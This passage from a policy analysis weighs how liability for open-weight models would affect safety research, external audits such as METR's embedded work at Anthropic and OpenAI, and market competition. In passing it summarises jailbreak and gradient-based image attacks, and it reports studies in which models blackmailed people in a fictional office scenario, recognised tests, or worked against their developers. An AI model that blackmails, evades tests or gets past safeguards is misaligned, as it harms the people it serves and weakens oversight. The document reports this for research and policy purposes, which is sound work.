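Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract every model reported as used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used a language model for research or studied one. A smaller analysis, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, covers only safety research.

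| Count | Papers | Use of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Language-processing papers, 2023 to mid-2026 | 53.6% used an open model and 47.8% a closed one, with some using both |
| Dunivin | Papers from the first half of 2026 that used one family of models | 44.0% chose an open family |
| Dunivin | Papers from the first half of 2026 that used several families | 87.2% included an open one |
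| *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* | 330 safety papers and posts, 2019 to 2025 | 64.2% used both kinds, 25.8% only open and 8.2% only closed models through an API |

90% of the safety papers used an open model, but this doesn't mean that 90% needed one, because many researchers prompt an open model because it is cheap or to compare it with others. Without open models, the 25.8% of papers that used only open models would have had to change their experiments, and the papers that used both open and closed models would have lost part of their comparison. Among the most cited safety papers, a higher share used both (72.0%) and a lower share used only open models (12.9%).

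Researchers in other sciences also customise open models much more often than closed ones. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, found customisation in 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model adoptions. It also found that use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones.

American courts can reach Meta far more easily than a company in Hangzhou. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open choices in Dunivin's single-family papers for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for half, while Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. An American rule that made developers pay for what happens after release might not affect most of the open models that researchers now use.

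But researchers outside China depend less on Chinese models than these totals suggest. After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used an open model from outside China. If Western companies stopped releasing open models, these researchers could switch to Chinese ones, unless governments restricted those too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

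### What open weights have made possible

Miller and colleagues describe several safety findings that depended on access to model weights. In one project, researchers in Singapore compared the successive layers that process a request in Llama 2 and Mistral models and found a few that were largely responsible for refusing harmful requests. Editing those layers made the models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) without making them worse at answering harmless questions. Researchers with only API access could have recorded the refusals but not found or edited the layers.

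Another group attacked models that read images. With the weights, a researcher can calculate how each tiny change to a picture would alter the model's answer, then make the changes that push it towards the answer an attacker wants. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. One broke the model's safeguards, and another extracted private text from the conversation. This is alarming for any company that lets a model read pictures from strangers, and it is better to learn of the weakness from researchers than from attackers.

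A third group altered single layers of a model and found that even small edits could produce unacceptable answers about biotechnology and finance. A downstream firm that edits a model to correct one fact may therefore be wrong to assume that the rest of it will behave as before.

Some research on open weights exists only because developers publish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and on testing how dangerous a model becomes after tampering. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this before releasing it, but outsiders can repeat such a test only if they have the weights. If no developers published weights, this research would be less necessary, but if only some stopped, it would still be needed and researchers would have fewer models to work with.

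Other important findings did not require access to weights. In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave models a fictional office job and watched whether they would act against their employer. They tested hosted models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and also found blackmail in two open models. DeepSeek's R1 blackmailed someone in 79% of trials of the main scenario, according to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so after a small change to the prompt. The open models allowed others to study what happens inside a model while it decides to blackmail somebody, which the behavioural test could not show.

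### Research programmes and hosted fine-tuning

Hosts can give researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would reveal the probabilities behind a model's outputs, keep old versions available, allow flexible fine-tuning, offer related models of different sizes and explain how the developer trained the models. Companies have provided some of these features.

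Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists what seven companies offered in mid-2025. Anthropic gave safety researchers free API credit, usually $1,000, under its standard usage policies. It had also given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. OpenAI let the public fine-tune some models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that statistically sound experiments through an API can get expensive, so credit helps, but it only provides more of the access that paying customers already have. Greenblatt's access went much further, but a company can grant that to only a limited number of outside researchers.

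Hosted fine-tuning gives researchers limited control over training. When Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's service, researchers could upload at most 512 megabytes of training data and set a few options. They could see a few measures of training progress, but could not see what was changing inside the model or use their own training methods. They could therefore test whether a set of examples made a model behave worse, but could not investigate why or test a new way of preventing it. Miller and colleagues found that most of the fine-tuning studies in their open-model sample could not have used the service.

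Hosted access has become worse in at least one respect. For *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues needed the probabilities that models assign to possible next words. They could get these for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families, which don't reveal them to users. Miller and colleagues attribute such limits partly to intellectual property, because a model is easier to copy when its developer reveals more.

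A reader of *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 LessWrong post, expects this to change. He argues that AI companies will increasingly want systems that stay secure even if an employee is untrustworthy, and that a fine-tuning service safe enough for untrusted employees would be much cheaper to open to outsiders. That is plausible, though a company could build such a system and still use it only internally.

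### Running experiments on somebody else's copy

For research on a model's internals, the best substitute for having the weights is a service that runs experiments on the computers that hold them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research project funded by the US National Science Foundation, does this for open models. A researcher writes code specifying what to read or change at chosen points inside the model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). The software turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to a shared server, which inserts them into the model's normal calculation and returns the results. In the paper's example, setting three neurons to a high value makes a Llama model finish the phrase "The truth is the" with something like "lie".

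Using a hosted model saves researchers a great deal of money and engineering. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, which few university groups have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) charges researchers nothing, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models available.

NDIF can offer these models only because their developers published them, so it cannot replace open release. But the method doesn't require publication. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed it partly as a standard for structured access, and a closed developer could run the same software on its own servers. The developer would have to worry about researchers reconstructing the model from what they read, so it would probably restrict who gets access and which experiments they can run.

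A current-control rule could also affect a service like NDIF, which runs the models on shared machines and so would be the party in control if they caused harm. The risk is small, because researchers use the service to measure neurons, not to give medical advice to the public. Still, it would be odd if the company that trained the model were exempt while the university that ran it for science could be liable. A legislature could avoid this with a safe harbour for research.

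### Sharing weights with vetted researchers

A developer can also give vetted researchers the weights, or deeper access to them. Meta's OPT-175B, released in 2022, had an access programme for researchers in universities, government and civil society, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest reserving some downloads for credentialed researchers, as part of a scheme in which openness depends on evidence of safety. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a framework for access to closed models that covers independent researchers as well as evaluation companies.

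Vetted sharing would preserve much of the research on model internals while keeping a dangerous model away from most criminals. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* raises the worry that access programmes will favour institutions that already have the most resources. A graduate student in Nairobi can download Qwen now, but she may not have the affiliation, security certificate or contacts that a vetting committee wants.

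Liability could discourage vetted sharing too. If courts held developers liable for careless private transfers, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the stolen copy, but hesitated to treat publication itself as careless, lawyers might advise against vetted sharing, even though it is safer. Legislators who want a release-responsibility rule to move developers from publication to vetted sharing, rather than to complete secrecy, would need to protect developers who share carefully.

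### Refusals, bans and contract terms

Safety researchers often ask models for things that hosts try to prevent. A company's monitoring system can easily mistake someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack for someone planning one. In replies to the post *Model access for third parties*, one researcher wrote that safeguards against hacking had been "a huge issue" for work on AI control, which develops ways to supervise a model that may be working against its users. Another found Anthropic's Fable model unusable for some research on how developers train models, even with toy examples. A third had used about two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) on similar work without trouble. These are a few people's experiences, and the post predicts that safeguards will not be a major barrier.

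Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks companies for a safe harbour for researchers, rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and faster appeals when moderation catches a researcher by mistake. This safe harbour would protect the person testing the model, unlike the legislative ones that protect developers. Without it, a researcher may have broken the terms of service in finding a serious flaw, and may lose the account needed to finish the study.

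Open models have licence terms too, but a company hosting a model can close a user's account immediately, while the publisher of a downloaded model would have to find out about a breach and then sue.

A liability rule that falls mainly on hosts would probably make them stricter. A host that blocks a suspicious request avoids a possible lawsuit, and it loses little if the request came from a researcher. Researchers' reports also put a company on notice, as Starbuck's letters did for Google, and a plaintiff could later ask why the company did not act. Some companies would respond by fixing the flaw, and others by making testing harder. A court could encourage the first response by treating a company's decision to give researchers access as evidence of reasonable care.

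### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Science depends on other people being able to repeat an experiment, but a host may update a model without telling anyone. It also eventually shuts down old versions because each one costs money to run.

Dong and colleagues checked each closed model in their sample against the provider's retirement dates. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one that the company had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% had used at least one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every model used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version, so even when a model is still available, readers often can't tell which version produced the result. Dong and colleagues also cite researchers who examined 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models and could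 not fully reproduce any of them.

Researchers face similar trouble when they don't know how the host built a model. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to the human feedback he believed its developer had used in training. After publication, he heard from several credible sources that the developer had not trained it that way, which made his explanation irrelevant.

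A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it unchanged ten years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open model wherever possible, and says reviewers may reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without addressing the problems with using them. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that nobody can repeat a model's training from the weights alone, without the data and code.

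The advice also cannot help a researcher studying a particular closed model, such as the latest Claude, because she has to test that model itself. Stable versions would help her, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could provide them without publishing the weights, for instance by depositing retired models with a trusted archive that runs experiments on request. A current-control rule would discourage this, because every old model a host kept running would continue to expose it to claims, and old models usually have weaker safeguards than new ones.

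### Whether findings on open models carry over

The main reason to think withholding weights would do little harm to safety research is that the models people worry about most are already closed. Losing access to Llama's weights matters less if findings about Llama don't apply to Claude.

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested part of this. They gave eleven models from four families 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage, and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far that preference shifted, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. Finally, they measured how much of the variation in a closed model's results an open model's results could explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

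For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, agreement was 0.67 for the answers but 0.40 for the effect of deleting sentences. So an open model predicts a closed model's answers fairly well, but is much worse at predicting which parts of the text drive those answers. The 0.67 also overstates how well open models predict closed ones, because the two often agree by both getting the right answer. When Chlenski and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with GPT-4o separately on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", agreement fell from 0.66 to 0.42 or less.

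They also looked at attention, a measure interpretability researchers often use to see which words a model is drawing on at each step. The open models' attention patterns matched each other closely, but an open model's attention explained almost none of the effect of deleting sentences from a closed model's input. An auditor would therefore have learned almost nothing about a decision by GPT-4o from studying Llama's attention.

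The experiment used short classification tasks on models that are now old, so the numbers may differ for agents that work for hours. It also concerns explanations of particular answers, which are the hardest to transfer. A method can transfer even when a specific explanation does not. For example, if someone develops a way to find the layers that control refusals in Llama, Anthropic's staff can apply it to Claude and find different layers.

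Open models also behave worse on average, at least in some tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored how well aligned 24 models' behavior was in difficult scenarios. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest scorers were all open. The rate at which open models misbehave is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for closed ones. Openness itself does not seem to cause the gap, since OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which is open, came seventh. Developers that spend more on safety training get better scores, and most of them keep their models closed.

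The limited capability of open models is a smaller obstacle to safety research than it used to be. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wondered whether it was worth studying how open models keep track of variables when they could barely do it. By 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. But when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers, they found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, even though much better ones were available to download. Cost and engineering difficulty explain part of this. The typical open model in Dong and colleagues' sample has 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card.

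### Research inside the companies

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that important safety work has to happen on the most capable models, which would make research inside companies matter most. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* tests this claim by using a language model to score whether the main results of 477 papers and posts could have come from weaker models. By its scoring, 13 of them, or 2.7%, needed a frontier model, and 86.5% of interpretability papers needed only non-frontier models. The share that needed a frontier model was highest, at 8.9%, in work on controlling and monitoring models, since it is hard to test supervision on a model too weak to evade it.

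The author hand-checked only ten of the labels and agreed with five. None of the disagreements were about whether a paper needed frontier models, and a version of the test deliberately biased towards finding such papers still put only 5% of a sample in that group. A more serious limitation is that the count excludes unpublished company research, where work that needs unreleased models would be. Company researchers also contributed to 36.3% of the papers but 52.0% of the highly cited ones.

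Company research probably matters more per paper, but outside research is also valuable because the two groups study different things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared safety papers from five large companies and six universities and found that company work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Outsiders can also check companies' claims about their own models, and they have less reason to want a reassuring answer.

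Liability would leave companies' internal research mostly intact, because their staff would have the weights however the company released the model. A gentler rule would not give outside researchers access to the strongest models. *Model access for third parties* describes unreleased models as the largest gap in access between insiders and outsiders, and notes that in late June 2026 the most powerful ones were not for sale at any price. No company was about to publish the weights of those models, so a rule against publication would not have caused the gap.

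### Weights that are already public

A new liability rule would affect future releases, but it could not take away model weights that researchers have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats this permanence as a danger, though the same permanence guarantees researchers continued access. Even if Meta never published weights again, researchers could still study Muse Spark Open.

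Open models that have already been released would remain useful longer for some research than for other research. Researchers could use old models for years to study basic questions about how networks store facts or learn to refuse requests. Research on agents and on supervising capable models would suffer sooner. If every developer stopped releasing model weights today, open models' lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks would grow from four to seven months to 16 to 19 months within a year, assuming the frontier kept advancing at its present pace. Dunivin's figures suggest that researchers want to move to newer models quickly. Among papers that studied several model families, the share that included a Llama model fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026.

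A complete stop to open-weight releases is unlikely, though, because Chinese developers would have little reason to join it. Under a release-responsibility rule, Western companies would more likely keep publishing small models and withhold their most capable ones, since the legal risk grows with what a model can do. That would hurt control research more than interpretability research, which would lose relatively little.

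*Position* (2025) proposes something close to this. It would require frontier companies to release small "analog" models, which are scaled-down versions of their main ones. It argues that interpretability tools mature faster on open models and that networks of different sizes often represent ideas in similar ways. Small models add little danger, so their publishers would owe little even under a strict rule. Chlenski and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the models they tested did not rely on the same evidence despite having similar representations. An analog trained on the same data by the same methods might match its larger version better than Llama matches GPT-4o, and a company that has both could measure how well.

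## What external auditors can see

A hospital deciding whether to trust a chatbot before buying it needs an audit, which is an independent check on a particular developer's model or conduct. Researchers can learn a good deal about how language models work from a scaled-down model, but auditors need access to the model being audited. For some questions, they also need to see how the company trains and supervises it.

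### Why questions and answers are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside checks on the leading closed models had consisted almost entirely of sending in questions and reading the answers. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions this way. Even if the painkiller chatbot answers ten thousand questions safely, a misspelt brand name might still produce a dangerous answer. She can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so she won't know whether the model is safe or a filter is hiding its mistakes. A developer that learns her questions beforehand can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

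With white-box access, an auditor could calculate which changes to a question push the model towards failure. The altered questions often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. She could also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities the developer trained away return, which Casper and colleagues note can take only a few harmful examples. And she could look for evidence that a failure will not happen. If she suspects that a model panders to its users' politics, for example, finding nothing in its internal activity that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones is better evidence against pandering than any number of balanced answers.

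Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documents and internal test results behind a model. Unlike the weights, these show what the company knew and what it did about it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model, shows how the real system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. This position is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs more than the minimum.

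Events since 2024 have strengthened the argument for outside-the-box access in particular. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, added that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on its model. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently.

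### Auditing a file and auditing a company

| What an auditor might check | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Anyone can | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service |
| Its internals, and its behaviour after tampering | Anyone can | Only auditors to whom the company or the law gives access |
| Training data and internal test results | Only if the developer discloses them | Only if the developer discloses them |
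| Monitoring of users | Each operator has its own system, or none | An auditor inside the company can |
| Altered copies in use | Only those that people post publicly | An auditor inside the company can check customised versions that it hosts |
| Models the company has not released | No, unless the company gives access | Only if the company gives access or the law compels it |

An auditor of open weights doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't choose her, narrow her questions or edit her report. But she normally starts after the weights are published, so if she finds something dangerous, she can only warn people.

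She also audits the file the developer published, which may differ a lot from what the public uses. In the painkiller story, she could download the model and find its dosage errors, but the firm's chatbot has its own fine-tuning, instructions and filters. She would need the firm's permission to test those properly. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, makes a similar point about agents in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one.

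Open weights also help people audit closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's internals to develop an attack, then tried it on the closed model. If liability led developers to stop publishing weights, auditors of closed models would gradually lose this method too, since they would have to develop their attacks on ageing models.

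### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

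Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, confidential communications with lawyers and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed content.

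METR's first large report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November, under a broader rule that let the company redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

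METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

The access still revealed information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. After reading it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed about how near the company was to its own limits, concluding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section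 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, and said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

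### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's own terms.

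| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |
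| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid. OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI declined. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for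 such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The rule on employee conversations may matter most for liability. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, OpenAI's confirmation would be excellent evidence for anyone suing the company, so its lawyers would have a reason to refuse. Apollo could then report the refusal.

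External auditors may also lack independence. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That makes its findings more useful to OpenAI than to a regulator who wants a disinterested opinion.

### Access that the law compels

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can narrow or end them. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including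 source code. Casper and colleagues note that Google, lobbying over a draft of the Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This kind of legal duty can apply whether a developer hosts its model or publishes the weights, so it favors neither choice.

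In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors in the United States follow common standards, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. An AI auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without knowing whether the plan was good. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, which the redactions at Anthropic prevented.

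### Testers whom nobody invited

Much useful testing comes from people who have no agreement with the developer. Mozilla requested a safe harbour for them, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It would also promise not to suspend accounts for such research, and could let an independent body such as a university decide who qualifies.

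A company's promise to a tester binds only that company, so it would not protect her from a prosecutor or from a third party whose system she damaged. The promise could also worry a host's lawyers, because someone might pose as a researcher, get past the safeguards and hurt people. A host that is liable for whatever its servers produce would want a narrow promise, unless the legislature also protected it from claims over tests it had properly approved.

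### When testing creates evidence

External auditors rely heavily on the developer's own findings to decide where to look. Their audits therefore also suffer when fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason not to investigate its model. Ramakrishnan finds this effect especially disturbing because society largely depends on the same companies to discover new risks.

Suppose the developer of the painkiller model finds before release that one answer in ten thousand recommends an overdose. If it fixes the problem, the record of the test and the fix is good evidence of care. If it can only reduce the problem and releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can use the test record to show that it knew of the danger. A developer that never ran the test might still lose, because a court could find the omission careless. That argument is weakest for unfamiliar dangers, where no customary test exists and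 a jury would have trouble calling a developer careless for not inventing one.

An embedded auditor makes this calculation harder for a company. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold is now public, and a future plaintiff could quote it. Even a passage removed from a published report could reach court, since a judge can order a company to produce documents. But Anthropic said it made its redactions for competitive reasons, and nothing in the episode shows that fear of lawsuits played a part.

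Ramakrishnan concludes that courts cannot solve this by adjusting liability rules. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks beforehand. Compulsory audits would prevent developers from choosing to stay ignorant. But companies will fight harder over an audit's scope if every finding can reach a jury, while a rule that kept findings out of court would deprive victims of their best evidence. A legislature could instead let juries see the findings but bar punitive damages based on risks that the developer itself found and promptly reported.

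### Whether compelled access could replace open weights

Compelled access could be better than open weights for a regulator or a well-funded evaluator. It can include training records, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and an auditor who gets access before release can still change the outcome.

Giving external auditors access to a model would help far fewer people than releasing its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. METR is also one of the four assessors at OpenAI, so the same small group would be checking two of the strongest developers. A firm that wants to test a model on its own patients' questions before building on it would not be chosen as an inspector, nor would a journalist or a scientist who thinks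 METR used the wrong method. Solaiman notes that reproducing a test may require the weights.

An injured person could also lose access to evidence. If the firm in the painkiller story kept its downloaded copy, her expert witness could run the same model that gave the overdose. With a hosted model, the expert would need a court order, and the developer might have replaced that version by then.

Casper and colleagues describe a partial substitute that could serve many more auditors. A company would run the auditors' analyses on its own servers, much as NDIF does for researchers with open models. Auditors could write tests with full access to a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some results, such as certain products of weights and internal activity, could let an auditor reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for settling disputes when a company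 objects to a request.

The strongest models are already closed, so compelled access to them would clearly help auditors. But auditors would lose access to the weights of models that a developer would have published but now hosts because of a release-responsibility rule. If that developer is too small to count as a large frontier developer, Illinois's audit requirement will not apply to it, and outsiders could examine the model only as far as the developer's API and terms of service allow.

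## Effects on competition

Open weights affect how many AI products customers can choose from and what those products cost, so a liability rule that led developers to withhold weights could leave customers with fewer suppliers and higher prices. It could also make audits less useful, because a hospital warned by an auditor about its chatbot benefits most from the warning if it can buy a different one.

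### How open weights could increase competition

A company that builds on published weights avoids the largest cost of entering the market, training a model. By August 2025, according to the commentary in AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. The think tank Brookings argues that open weights let anyone build and sell software that fits a model to a particular job, as Claude Code fits Anthropic's models to programming. Outsiders can do some of this through an API, so the weights matter most to entrants that need to change the model itself or keep customers' data on their own machines.

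Several companies can also sell the same open model and undercut one another. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Cheap open models may also hold down the price of closed ones, because customers can threaten to switch. Nagle and Yue think this is likely but do not measure it, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would charge if DeepSeek did not exist.

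A customer that holds a model's weights depends less on one supplier, because it can take the model elsewhere if a host raises its prices or closes. The open letter on open weights that Microsoft published emphasized this benefit. But old weights do not improve, and Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries building on Chinese models come to depend on the next release, which the developer can withhold.

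### What customers chose and what they paid

Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for paid access to language models. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer, weighted by use, and open models cost $0.23, or 87% less.

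Quality explained only part of the gap in use between open and closed models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In early 2024, they took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test, but by early 2025 they took 13. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that customers avoided the models because they were open.

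Customers have since moved towards open models, at least on OpenRouter. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put their share at 22% to 25% for most of 2025, with a brief peak of 35% that he attributes to new Chinese models (Tunguz 2025). In a later snapshot, which Tunguz reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open models produced 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter could attribute to a named open or closed model.

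Token share overstates how much revenue moved to open models. If open models were still about 85% cheaper, their 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only about a quarter of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers used closed models for high-value work and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. Overall, a model's price had little to do with how much customers used it. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably try open models more readily than a bank or a hospital with a long contract.

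### Two estimates of what open models are worth

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using more open models. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark, then calculated what customers would have spent if all the closed model's traffic had moved to it. In the middle case, spending would have fallen by 70.6%. They applied that percentage to a market of $35.1 billion, a figure they projected from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Other estimates of the market's size gave savings of up to $48.3 billion.

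This number measures savings that customers did not take, so it is a poor guide to what they would lose if liability ended open releases. Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation is more useful. It moves everyone using an open model to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well, which raises spending across the market by only $350 million to $1.23 billion. The rise is small because few customers used open models and some closed models, such as Google's smallest, were already cheap.

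The smaller estimate has three gaps, all of which make it understate the loss. It assumes that closed models would cost the same without open rivals. It leaves out fine-tuned models and copies that companies run on their own machines, for which an API is the poorest substitute. It also describes 2025, when open models had a much smaller share of OpenRouter's traffic. Özcan and colleagues note that there are few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, and nobody seems to have filled these gaps yet.

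### Ergo against Opus 5.5

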